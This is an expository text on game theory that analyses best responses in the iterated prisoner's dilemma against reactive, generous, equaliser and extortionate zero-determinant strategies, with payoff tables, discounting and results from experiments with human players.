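Copying the opponent is a poor reply, even when errors are very rare. If both players play tit-for-tat and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Errors reduce the average payoff of two tit-for-tat players to that of two players who toss a coin every round, according to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*.

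With the usual payoffs, that average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however small the error rate e is, as long as it isn't zero. A learner that always cooperates earns 3(1 − e), which is 2.7 at an error rate of 10% and 2.97 at 1%. Because it keeps cooperating after a mistaken defection, the opponent goes back to cooperating in the next round.

### How much an opponent can forgive

Generous tit-for-tat is one remedy for these cycles of retaliation, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* recounts. It always cooperates after the learner cooperates, so y = 1, and it still cooperates with probability z after a defection. The learner's best response depends on how large z is:

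| z | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect | Payoff pair under the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | (3, 3) |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 | (3.1, 2.1) |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.7 | 4.2 | (4.2, 0.2) |

Always cooperating is a best response when z ≤ 1/3, and always defecting is a best response when z ≥ 3/5. At z = 1/3, where the opponent forgives exactly a third of defections, the learner earns 3 per round on average whether it always cooperates or alternates. The opponent earns 3 if the learner always cooperates but only 2.17 if it alternates, so its payoff depends on how the learner breaks the tie. A slightly smaller z removes this risk by making alternating worse for the learner than always cooperating.

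For general payoffs, Glynatsi and colleagues give the largest z at which the learner can't do better than always cooperating as the smaller of two numbers:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

The left-hand number is the limit on forgiveness that stops alternating from beating constant cooperation, and the right-hand number is the limit that stops constant defection from beating it. With the usual payoffs the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so a designer who checked only against constant defection would allow too much forgiveness. The left-hand number is smaller whenever T − R is greater than P − S, which is also the condition for alternating to earn more than the average of the payoffs from constant cooperation and constant defection.

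### When the learner is reactive too

A learner must remember its own last move to alternate between cooperating and defecting. A learner that reacts only to the opponent's last move can't alternate reliably, so it may earn less than the best response.

Suppose the learner cooperates with probability u after the opponent cooperates and v after the opponent defects. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives the share of rounds in which it cooperates as

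f = [z(u − v) + v] / [1 − (u − v)(y − z)]

when all four probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The opponent's share is then g = z + (y − z)f. In the long run, the two players' moves in the same round are independent of each other, so mutual cooperation takes up a share fg of all rounds. The learner's move in round 10 depends on the opponent's move in round 9, which depends on the learner's move in round 8, and so on. The opponent's move in round 10 depends on the learner's move in round 9 and the opponent's in round 8. These two chains never share a move.

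This independence rules out the good timing that makes alternating profitable. Against (0.9, 0.4), the payoff of a reactive learner is

2.6 + 0.6f − 0.5f²

which is highest at f = 0.6, where it equals 2.78. The learner can reach that by cooperating at random in 60% of rounds, without looking at the opponent at all. Tit-for-tat leads to f = 0.8 and earns 2.76. Alternating earns 2.9, so a learner restricted to reactive replies falls short by at least 0.12 per round.

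In an example from *Direct Reciprocity*, a learner playing (0.7, 0.1) meets an opponent playing (0.9, 0.3). The learner cooperates in 7/16 of rounds and earns 2.57 per round, while the opponent cooperates in 9/16 and earns 1.94. The chapter notes that the less generous player, here the learner, earns more. But neither player is playing a best response. The learner would earn 2.75 by alternating between cooperation and defection, which would also raise the opponent's payoff to 2.25. The opponent would earn 2.1 by always cooperating against (0.7, 0.1).

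### An opponent that plays by chance alone

If y = z, the learner's moves have no effect on the opponent, so the learner should always defect, just as in a single round. Against a fair coin, the learner averages 3 and the opponent 0.5 if the learner always defects. If it always cooperates, the learner averages 1.5 and the opponent 4. Alternating earns the learner 2.25, halfway between 1.5 and 3, because the timing of defections no longer matters.

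Wang and Lin derive this case as a corollary of their theorem that always defecting is best whenever q3 ≤ q1 ≤ q4 ≤ q2. The condition holds when all four probabilities are equal. It also holds for (0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6), an opponent from one of their examples that cooperates most often after the learner has exploited it. Always defecting against that opponent gives the payoff pair (4, 0.25), while always cooperating earns the learner only 0.75.

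A reactive opponent written as a memory-one strategy is (y, z, y, z), where y is its probability of cooperating after the learner cooperates and z is its probability of cooperating after the learner defects. The sufficient condition for always defecting to be best therefore reduces to y ≤ z. This condition isn't necessary. The opponent (0.5, 0.3) is more likely to cooperate after cooperation, yet always defecting earns 2.2 per round against it, compared with 1.95 for alternating and 1.5 for always cooperating. For cooperation to be worthwhile, it must make the opponent cooperate often enough to make up for the payoff the learner gives up by not defecting.

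Wang and Lin also use the corollary to comment on backward induction. In their view, people who use backward induction implicitly assume that the previous round doesn't affect the current decision, and an opponent who ignores the past gives the learner no reason to cooperate. They conclude that any explanation of cooperation has to take the history of play into account.

In backward induction, players' disregard for the past is a consequence of their rationality, not an assumption, as in this account. The account's conclusion about history still holds for a fixed opponent, as a finite match shows. Suppose the opponent is (0.9, 0.1) and the learner knows the match's length. The learner defects in the last round. In the round before, cooperating lowers its payoff in that round by at most 2 and raises its expected payoff in the last round by 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. In any earlier round, cooperating still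 loses at most 2 and raises the next round's expected payoff by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The learner therefore cooperates in every round except the last. Working backwards produces cooperation here because the opponent still reacts to the learner's previous move in the last round.

### Discounting

A learner that discounts future payoffs has less reason to cooperate, because the cost comes now and the reward comes a round later. If a reactive opponent's current chance of cooperating is x, the general test for always cooperating becomes

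1 + x ≤ 3γ(y − z)

After the first round, x is either y or z. When y > z, the temptation to defect is greatest at x = y, so the learner should always cooperate if 1 + y ≤ 3γ(y − z). It should always defect if 1 + z ≥ 4γ(y − z), where 4 is how much a learner that will defect next round gains if the opponent cooperates in that round. If neither condition holds, alternating is best.

| Opponent | Always defect | Alternate | Always cooperate |
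|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (1, 0) | γ up to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.67 | 0.67 and above |
| (0.9, 0.1) | γ up to 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.79 | 0.79 and above |
| (0.9, 0.4) | γ up to 0.70 | 0.70 and above | Never |
| Chance alone, y = z | Every γ | Never | Never |

Always cooperating becomes the best response at exactly γ = 2/3 against tit-for-tat and γ = 1.9/2.4 ≈ 0.79 against (0.9, 0.1). The learner therefore has to be noticeably more patient to justify cooperating in every round when the opponent has a 10% error rate.

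Against the opponent that defects forever after the first defection, the limit was ½. Comparing always cooperating with always defecting also gives ½ for tit-for-tat, but the limit rises to 2/3 because the learner can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. Alternating is possible because one cooperative move ends tit-for-tat's punishment. At γ = 0.6, a learner facing tit-for-tat that opens with cooperation earns a discounted total of 7.5 by always cooperating, 6.5 by always defecting, and 5/(1 − 0.36) = 7.81 by alternating, starting with defection.

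Discounting also reduces how often a generous opponent can forgive defection before the learner gains by defecting. With y = 1, always cooperating is a best response only if z ≤ 1 − 2/(3γ). At γ = 0.9 the limit is 0.26, compared with 1/3 when the learner maximizes its average payoff.

### The donation game

Many studies of reactive strategies use a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game. A player that cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b > c > 0, and a player that defects does nothing. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

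Defecting raises the learner's payoff by c in every round, whatever the opponent does, so T − R and P − S are equal. Alternating therefore earns exactly the average of the other two replies, so it can tie for best but can never be strictly best.

Wolfe and Plotkin explain the choice between the other two replies in terms of how often each player cooperates. If the learner cooperates in a share f of rounds, a reactive opponent cooperates in a share z + (y − z)f, so the learner's average payoff is

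bz + [b(y − z) − c] f

Each additional unit of cooperation costs the learner c and brings back b(y − z). If b(y − z) is greater than c, the learner should always cooperate, and if it is smaller, the learner should always defect. For two reactive players, putting in the learner's own share of cooperation gives their payoff formula:

[b(vr + z) − c(zs + v)] / (1 − rs)

Here r = y − z is the opponent's degree of reciprocity and s = u − v is the learner's. With b = 3 and c = 1, the opponent (0.9, 0.4) has r = 0.5, which is above c/b = 1/3. Always cooperating earns 1.7 against it, tit-for-tat 1.6, alternating 1.45 and always defecting 1.2. A learner with the usual payoffs should alternate against this same opponent, so a result for the donation game may not carry over to other versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

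The donation game is also easier for a learner that improves its strategy in small steps. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) sets b = 1 and differentiates the payoff with respect to each of a reactive learner's two probabilities. Both derivatives are positive if y − z > c and negative if y − z < c. As long as all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, every small step towards a higher payoff leads towards the best response, so the learner can't get stuck at a local maximum. With the usual payoffs, small steps would raise the payoff of a reactive learner facing (0.9, 0.4) only to 2.78.

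Discounting changes the rule very little. Cooperating costs c now and brings back b(y − z) one round later, so the learner should always cooperate if

γb(y − z) ≥ c

The opponent's current chance of cooperating doesn't appear in this condition, so the same move is best in every round. The condition is γ ≥ c/b against exact tit-for-tat. When b = 3 and c = 1, this gives γ ≥ 1/3, compared with γ ≥ 2/3 against (0.9, 0.4).

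For average payoffs, a generous opponent with y = 1 can forgive defections with probability up to 1 − c/b, or 2/3 in this example. At exactly that limit, b(y − z) equals c, so the learner earns b − c = 2 per round however often it cooperates. With the usual payoffs, no reactive opponent can make the learner's payoff independent of its moves, because the three replies never all earn the same, but an opponent that also takes its own last move into account can.

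## An opponent that fixes the learner's payoff

An equaliser is a memory-one opponent that gives the learner the same long-run average payoff whatever the learner does. The main example here is q = (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which differs from the earlier example, (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), only in q2. Every learner averages 2 per round against this equaliser.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) introduced equalisers. William Press rediscovered them by accident, as Press and Dyson recount in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). His program to search for stable pairs of strategies kept crashing at different points. These points all lay on a plane, and the program crashed there because it only worked if each player's strategy affected that player's own payoff.

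Equalisers belong to the class of zero-determinant strategies, which force a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs. Press and Dyson wrote that the algebra behind this class "allows much mischief", and Wang and Lin call equalisers "MisChief" strategies.

### The formula

An opponent that wants to be an equaliser can choose q1 and q4, within limits. Press and Dyson's formula then gives the other two probabilities:

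q2 = [q1(T − P) − (1 + q4)(T − R)] / (R − P)

q3 = [(1 − q1)(P − S) + q4(R − S)] / (R − P)

With the usual payoffs, these reduce to q2 = 2q1 − q4 − 1 and q3 = (1 − q1 + 3q4)/2. Choosing q1 = 0.9 and q4 = 0.1 gives q2 = 0.7 and q3 = 0.2. The learner's average is

[(1 − q1)P + q4R] / [(1 − q1) + q4]

This is a weighted average of P and R, with weights 1 − q1 and q4. In the example both weights are 0.1, so the learner gets the midpoint, 2. An equaliser can impose any payoff from P to R (here, 1 to 3), but none outside that range.

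| Equaliser | Learner's average |
|---|---|
| (1/2, 0, 1/4, 0) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 2 |
| (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | 2 |
| (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) | 3 |

Some choices of q1 and q4 fail because they would make q2 negative or q3 greater than 1. If q1 and q4 are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 22% of pairs work. The pair q1 = 1 and q4 = 0 gives Repeat, (1, 1, 0, 0), which is not an equaliser.

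Chen, Wang and Fu (2022) show in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* that a reactive strategy can be zero-determinant only if T + S = R + P. This holds in the donation game, where both sums equal b − c and some reactive opponents are equalisers. With the usual payoffs, T + S = 5 and R + P = 4, so no reactive opponent is an equaliser.

### Why the learner's average stays the same

*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) gives the shortest proof. It compares the learner's payoff in a round with the change in the opponent's cooperation from that round to the next. In the last column below, the opponent's current move is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection.

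| Outcome (opponent first) | Learner's payoff | Payoff minus 2 | Opponent's chance of cooperating next | Change in the opponent's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | +1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| CD | 5 | +3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| DC | 0 | −2 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| DD | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

Every point that the learner earns above 2 lowers the opponent's cooperation by 0.1, and every point below 2 raises it by 0.1. Over many rounds, the changes in between cancel out, and only the first and last levels of cooperation remain. If c₁ is the opponent's chance of cooperating in round 1 and c_(N+1) is its chance in the round after the last, the learner's expected total over N rounds is

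2N + 10 [c₁ − c_(N+1)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the expected total is always within 10 points of 2N. After 1,000 rounds, the expected average is between 1.99 and 2.01.

This argument holds however the learner chooses its moves, even if it remembers the whole match, knows q, or keeps changing its strategy. Unlike earlier proofs, Ueda's does not assume that the shares of the four outcomes converge in the long run.

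For an equaliser that imposes a payoff r, Ueda's general form is

q1 = 1 − (R − r)/W

q2 = 1 − (T − r)/W

q3 = (r − S)/W

q4 = (r − P)/W

W is 10 in the main example. These equations also explain the limits on r, because an r above R would make q1 greater than 1 and an r below P would make q4 negative.

A smaller W keeps the learner's expected total closer to rN. The equaliser (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) also imposes a payoff of 2, but its W is 3, so the expected total stays within 3 points of 2N. Ueda simulated this opponent against a player that moved at random after the first round, and the average total over a million matches stayed within that bound. The total in a single match can differ from 2N by more than 3 points by chance.

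### What the learner still controls

Although the learner cannot change its own average, it can change the opponent's.

| Reply to (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always defect | 2.00 | 0.75 |

The opponent's payoff is highest when the learner always cooperates and lowest when it always defects. The attainable payoff pairs therefore lie on a vertical line from (2, 0.75) to (2, 3.67). Every reply is a best response, so we can't predict where on that line the payoffs will fall just from knowing that the learner plays a best response.

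The opponent cannot also fix its own payoff. Press and Dyson repeated the calculation for a player that tries to set its own average payoff, and the only strategy with valid probabilities was (1, 1, 0, 0).

Every reply to an equaliser is a best response, so two equalisers that meet are in equilibrium. Each receives the average the other imposes. For example, if (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) meets (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3), the first averages 3 and the second averages 2.

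### Changing one probability

A small change to any of the four probabilities gives the learner a reason to prefer some replies. Suppose one probability rises by δ, and let f be the share of rounds that end in the outcome it follows. Ueda's sum then gives the learner's average as

2 + 10δf

For example, lowering q2 from 0.7 to 0.5 makes δ = −0.2, so the learner's average payoff is 2 minus twice the share of CD rounds. Always cooperating is the only way to avoid CD altogether, so it is the best response and still earns 2.

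The next table changes one probability at a time and leaves the other three alone.

| Change | Always cooperate | Always defect | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 up to 0.95 | 2.40 | 2.00 | Always cooperate |
| q1 down to 0.8 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Always defect |
| q2 up to 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | Cooperate only after the opponent defects (2.41) |
| q2 down to 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | Always cooperate |
| q3 up to 0.3 | 2.25 | 2.00 | Cooperate only after the opponent defects (2.38) |
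| q3 down to 0.1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Always defect |
| q4 up to 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.60 | Always defect |
| q4 down to 0.05 | 2.00 | 1.57 | Always cooperate |

Lowering any probability turns 2 into a ceiling on the learner's average, and raising any probability turns it into a floor.

Wang and Lin used the program Z3 to derive general results for two of these changes. They found that always cooperating is the best response when q2 is below the equaliser's value and the other three probabilities stay the same. When only q3 is below the equaliser's value, always defecting is best, because it is the only way to avoid DC, the outcome after which the opponent has become less cooperative. Wang and Lin's theorem for q3 is printed with the inequality reversed, so that always defecting is best when q3 is above the equaliser's value. This is wrong at q3 = 0.3, where always defecting earns 2 and always cooperating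 earns 2.25.

*Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hao, Li and Zhou, 2018) gives conditions that support this correction. With q2 = 0.7, an opponent can cap the learner's average payoff at 2 by keeping q1 at most 0.9, q3 at most 0.2 and q4 at most 0.1. If all three are instead at or above those values, the learner is guaranteed an average of at least 2. The equaliser is the only opponent with q2 = 0.7 that meets both sets of conditions.

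### The link to the test for always cooperating

For average payoffs, the test for always cooperating splits into two halves, one for rounds in which the opponent cooperates and one for rounds in which it defects:

T − R ≤ k(q1 − q2)

P − S ≤ k(q3 − q4)

As before, k = (R − S)/(1 − q1 + q3). For the equaliser, k is 10, the same as W, and both halves are equalities, 2 = 10 × 0.2 and 1 = 10 × 0.1. By defecting, the learner therefore loses exactly as much later as it gains now, whatever the opponent does in the current round. Conversely, any opponent for which both halves are equalities is an equaliser.

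Lowering q2 to 0.5 doubles the later cost in the first half from 2 to 4, so defecting against a cooperating opponent now loses more than it gains. Raising q3 to 0.3 lowers k to 7.5, which makes the later cost 1.5 in both halves. The gain from defecting is then larger than the later cost when the opponent cooperates, but smaller when the opponent defects. The best response in the table therefore defects after the opponent cooperates, when the opponent is likely to cooperate again, and cooperates after the opponent defects.

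### Cooperation without extortion

Always cooperating is also the best response to an extortionate opponent, which keeps its gain above P at a fixed multiple of the learner's. Wang and Lin therefore call the opponents with a lowered q2 "MisTort" strategies, a blend of "mischief" and "extortion", but they prove that no strategy is both MisTort and extortionate.

An equation from Chen and colleagues shows why. With the usual payoffs, every zero-determinant strategy satisfies

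q4 = 1 − 3q1 + 2(q2 + q3)

For given values of q1, q3 and q4, only one value of q2 satisfies this equation. An equaliser already has that value, so lowering q2 alone produces a strategy that is not zero-determinant. The new strategy therefore cannot be extortionate, because all extortionate strategies are zero-determinant. In the example, lowering q2 to 0.5 changes the right-hand side from 0.1 to −0.3, while q4 stays at 0.1.

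A learner may therefore do best by always cooperating even when its opponent is not an extortioner. The opponent (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) is not one, because it earns less than a learner that always defects, and an extortioner would earn more than any learner that averaged more than 1.

### What an indifferent learner does

Against an equaliser, a learner that maximises its average payoff has no reason to change its strategy. If it uses policy improvement, it finds no better move in any state and keeps the strategy it started with. The same happens if it adjusts its four probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff, because the slope is zero everywhere. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, prove that if the slope is zero at even one strategy whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the opponent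 is not (1, 1, 0, 0), then the opponent is an equaliser.

Discounting breaks the tie. The gain from defecting comes immediately and the equal cost comes later, so any discount factor below 1 makes the cost worth less than the gain. Always defecting is then the best response to (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at every γ below 1. These are the learner's discounted totals from a point just after mutual cooperation:

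| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21.9 | 25.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 202.3 | 206.4 | 4.1 |

The difference hardly grows as the learner becomes more patient, so its effect on the payoff per round shrinks towards zero.

An opponent that knows γ can still fix the learner's payoff. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, show that it only has to replace the 1 in each of Press and Dyson's two formulas with 1/γ. With the usual payoffs, such equalisers exist when γ is at least ½. For γ = 0.9, q1 = 0.9 and q4 = 0.1, the formulas give approximately (0.9, 0.59, 0.26, 0.1). The learner's discounted payoff per round now depends on the opponent's opening move. It is 2.36 if the opponent opens with cooperation and 1.64 if it opens with defection. Only learners with γ = 0.9 are indifferent to how they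 play against this opponent. A less patient learner should always defect, and a more patient one should always cooperate.

A learner that has to estimate its payoffs also faces noise. If it compares the average payoffs of two replies to an equaliser, any difference that remains over long trials is due to chance, so choosing the reply with the higher average is choosing at random.

When γ is below 1, the actions Q-learning compares do differ in true value, but the difference can be very small. At γ = 0.99, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only 0.047 more than cooperating, out of a total of about 206. With accurate estimates for the next states and a learning rate of 0.1, the opponent's move in a single round can shift the estimate for defecting by almost 1, about twenty times that difference. The learner may therefore keep switching between cooperation and defection for a long time.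 Starting from mutual cooperation, it would lose only about four points over the whole match even if it always cooperated, but its choice of strategy can move the opponent's long-run average payoff anywhere between 0.75 and 3.67.

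## An opponent that enforces an unequal split

An extortionate opponent ensures that its payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff, P, by χ times as much as the learner's does. Both payoffs are highest when the learner always cooperates, so the learner's best response also gives the opponent its largest lead. The main example is q = (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which Press and Dyson built for χ = 3. With P = 1, this opponent earns three points above 1 for every point the learner earns above 1.

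### Building the strategy

An equaliser ties the change in its cooperation from one round to the next to the learner's payoff. An extortioner ties it to both players' payoffs. With the usual payoffs, the expected change is

φ [(opponent's payoff − 1) − χ (learner's payoff − 1)]

where φ is a small positive number. For χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, this gives the four probabilities of the example:

| Outcome (opponent first) | Opponent's gain above 1 | Learner's gain above 1 | Bracket | Opponent's chance of cooperating next |
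|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent becomes less cooperative after rounds that gave the learner more than its share, and more cooperative after rounds that gave the learner less. As with an equaliser, these changes cancel out over a long match, so the bracket averages zero. The opponent therefore gains, on average, three times as much as the learner, whatever the learner does.

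The same steps for any χ give

q1 = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1)

q2 = 1 − φ(4χ + 1)

q3 = φ(χ + 4)

q4 = 0

The largest possible φ is 1/(4χ + 1), because a larger one would make q2 negative. Press and Dyson used half of that. The choice of φ doesn't affect the split. For example, when χ = 3, the largest φ gives the strategy (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforces the same split as the main example.

### What complying earns

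The attainable payoff pairs lie on a straight line that starts at (1, 1) and has a slope of 3.

| Reply to (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | Learner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Alternate | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tit-for-tat does no better than always defect because it makes the two players' average payoffs equal, and the only point on the line where they are equal is the payoff for mutual defection. The match ends in permanent mutual defection because neither player cooperates after a round in which both defect.

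Always cooperating is the best response for every χ and every allowed φ. In the test for always cooperating, with average payoffs and x as the opponent's current chance of cooperating, the later cost of a defection exceeds the immediate gain by

5(2 − x) / (3χ + 2)

which is positive for every x from 0 to 1. The margin shrinks as χ grows, and so does the learner's reward for complying:

| χ | Learner, always cooperating | Opponent | Learner's gain over always defecting |
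|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.54 | 3.31 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 3.94 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 4.13 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 4.31 | 0.03 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 4.33 | 0 |

The gain in the last column is 10/(3χ + 2). At χ = 1 the split is equal, and if φ is also 1/5, the strategy is tit-for-tat. As χ rises, the opponent cooperates less often with a learner that always cooperates, but always in more than one third of rounds. At one third, the learner would average 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as it gets by always defecting.

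### Patience

A learner that discounts future payoffs has a reason to defect even against this opponent. In the main example, the test for cooperating is strictest just after mutual cooperation, when x = 11/13. Defecting then gains 1.85 immediately, and the later loss outweighs this gain only if γ is at least 0.893, so a learner with a lower γ should not always cooperate.

Always defecting is the best response only up to γ = 0.63. At γ = 0.8, the best response is to cooperate except after mutual cooperation. Starting just after mutual cooperation, this earns a discounted total of 11.38, compared with 10.71 for always cooperating. The lowest γ at which always cooperating is best also depends on φ. It is 0.77 against (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which reacts more strongly to each outcome.

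An opponent that knows γ can adjust its probabilities to make cooperation the learner's best response again. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) gives the equations for this. For χ = 3 and γ = 0.8, one solution is (0.95, 0.275, 0.525, 0), where the opponent defects first. The learner's best response is then to always cooperate, and the discounted payoffs per round are 1.91 and 3.73, the same as the averages in the original example. No such opponent exists for χ = 3 if γ is below 9/13 (about 0.69), because q1 would have to exceed 1.

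### Learners that improve in small steps

A learner doesn't need to know q to end up cooperating. Suppose it starts by always defecting, then occasionally tries cooperating after mutual defection. It loses one point on each attempt because the opponent defects in that round. The opponent then cooperates in an average of 7/13 rounds before mutual defection returns. The learner has gone back to defecting by then, so it gains four extra points in each round the opponent cooperates. Its net gain per attempt is 4 × 7/13 − 1 ≈ 1.15 points, so a small move away from always defecting raises its score.

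Press and Dyson simulated a learner playing against an extortioner with χ = 5. The learner repeatedly made small changes to its four probabilities, always in a direction that raised its own payoff. Each of the ten runs used a different weighting of the probabilities, which determined how easily the learner could change each one. All ten ended at the payoffs for full cooperation, 1.59 for the learner and 3.94 for the opponent. Press and Dyson conjectured that the learner always has a path to full cooperation along which its payoff keeps rising, at least for the game's usual payoffs.

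Chen and Zinger later proved a stronger result, as Mirani and McAvoy recount, about adapting paths, along which the learner's payoff keeps rising until no small change can raise it further. If 2P < S + T < 2R, every adapting path against an extortioner ends at the highest payoff the learner can get, which it reaches by cooperating fully. The usual payoffs satisfy this condition, since 2 < 5 < 6. The theorem covers all zero-determinant opponents whose payoff rises with the learner's.

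The left half of the condition matters because the net gain from the first attempt at cooperation is proportional to S + T − 2P, which turns negative when P is high enough. If P is 2.7 instead of 1 and χ = 3, always cooperating still earns the learner more than always defecting, 2.84 against 2.7. But each occasional attempt to cooperate after mutual defection loses 0.21 points, so a learner that takes only small profitable steps stays at always defect. Mirani and McAvoy found learners stuck at such local maxima in simulations where the condition failed.

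Miyagawa and colleagues extended the theorem to discounted payoffs, using opponents whose probabilities were adjusted for the discount factor γ. With the usual payoffs, their result covers every γ above ½ for which the opponent exists. With discounting, the learner also chooses a fifth probability, that of cooperating in the first round. They proved that raising any of the other four never lowers the learner's payoff. Raising the fifth sometimes lowers it, but increases it once the learner has raised the others as far as it can. Every path therefore ends with the learner cooperating in the first round and continuing to cooperate.

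The path can be long. In one simulated game, the learner needed 247 steps at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and 9,841 steps at γ = 0.34, just above the theorem's minimum for that game.

### An ultimatum that nobody can renegotiate

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of learner. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff without considering how the opponent might respond. A player with a theory of mind recognises that the opponent may change strategy in response to its moves.

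They argue that the match becomes an ultimatum game for a player with a theory of mind. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Defecting against an extortioner amounts to rejecting the proposed division. It lowers both players' payoffs but may persuade the extortioner to accept a smaller χ.

Press and Dyson describe an extortioner who has set a strategy and "gone to lunch". Refusing the unequal split then lowers the learner's payoff by 0.91 points per round at χ = 3 and cannot change the extortioner's strategy. A fixed opponent never responds to refusal, so a learner has reason to refuse only if it doubts that the opponent is fixed, or if it values something besides its own payoff.

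The refusing player can also be described as following a single strategy with a very long memory. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) describes any player who changes strategy to influence the opponent this way. A player gains nothing extra from a long memory against a fixed memory-one opponent, but can gain from it against an opponent that also adapts.

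Shulman mainly wanted to challenge what commentators had said about Press and Dyson's paper. He called the result "astounding" but rejected the claim that it overturned the case for tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat had done well in tournaments, where a strategy meets many others and its total score counts. It never outscores its opponent in a match by more than the opening and final rounds can account for. It succeeds by reaching mutual cooperation, and high payoffs, with many partners.

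An extortioner does well against a single opponent that adapts to it, but it averages only 1 against tit-for-tat, and two extortioners also average 1 against each other. Shulman cites a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin with about twenty strategies. An extortioner with χ = 2 won more matches than any strategy except always defect, but it came second to last in total points, ahead only of always defect. The tournament supports Shulman's point about the claims, but it doesn't test Press and Dyson's prediction, because fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat don't learn to comply.

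### People often refuse

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested the prediction on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four fixed computer strategies. The students did not know how long the match would last or that they were playing a program.

Two of the strategies were extortionate, including (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), and two were generous, meaning they let the other player do at least as well as they did. The payoffs were the usual ones, in units of ten euro cents. The table gives the results on the usual scale, along with the long-run average each program would earn if the student always cooperated.

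| Program | Students | Program's average | Average under full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion, χ = 3 | 16 | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Mild extortion, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 2.35 | 3.00 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The extortioners scored higher than the students they played, as the theory guarantees. But they scored lower than the generous programs, because students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extortioners, compared with 67.7% against generous programs. Cooperation with extortioners rose from 30.3% in the first ten rounds to 39.7% in the last ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. In those last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

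Weak incentives can't explain this gap. In the long run, switching from always defecting to always cooperating gains a player 0.91 points per round against the strong extortioner and only 0.77 against the strongly generous program. Hilbe and colleagues instead interpret the refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. Cooperating 10% less often against the strong extortioner cost a student about 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions.

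A simpler habit, copying the program's last move, may also have contributed. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. An extortioner defects often, so a student who mostly copies it will defect often too, whether or not they want to punish it.

### Longer matches against a known program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds were too few and that it mattered who people thought they were playing. They had 256 students at Zhejiang University play either the strong extortioner or the strongly generous program from the earlier experiment. They also varied the match length and whether students knew their opponent was a computer program, with 32 students in each of the eight groups.

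| Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Which program scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortion, 2.94 against 2.26 |
| 500 | No | Generosity |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 60 | No | Generosity |

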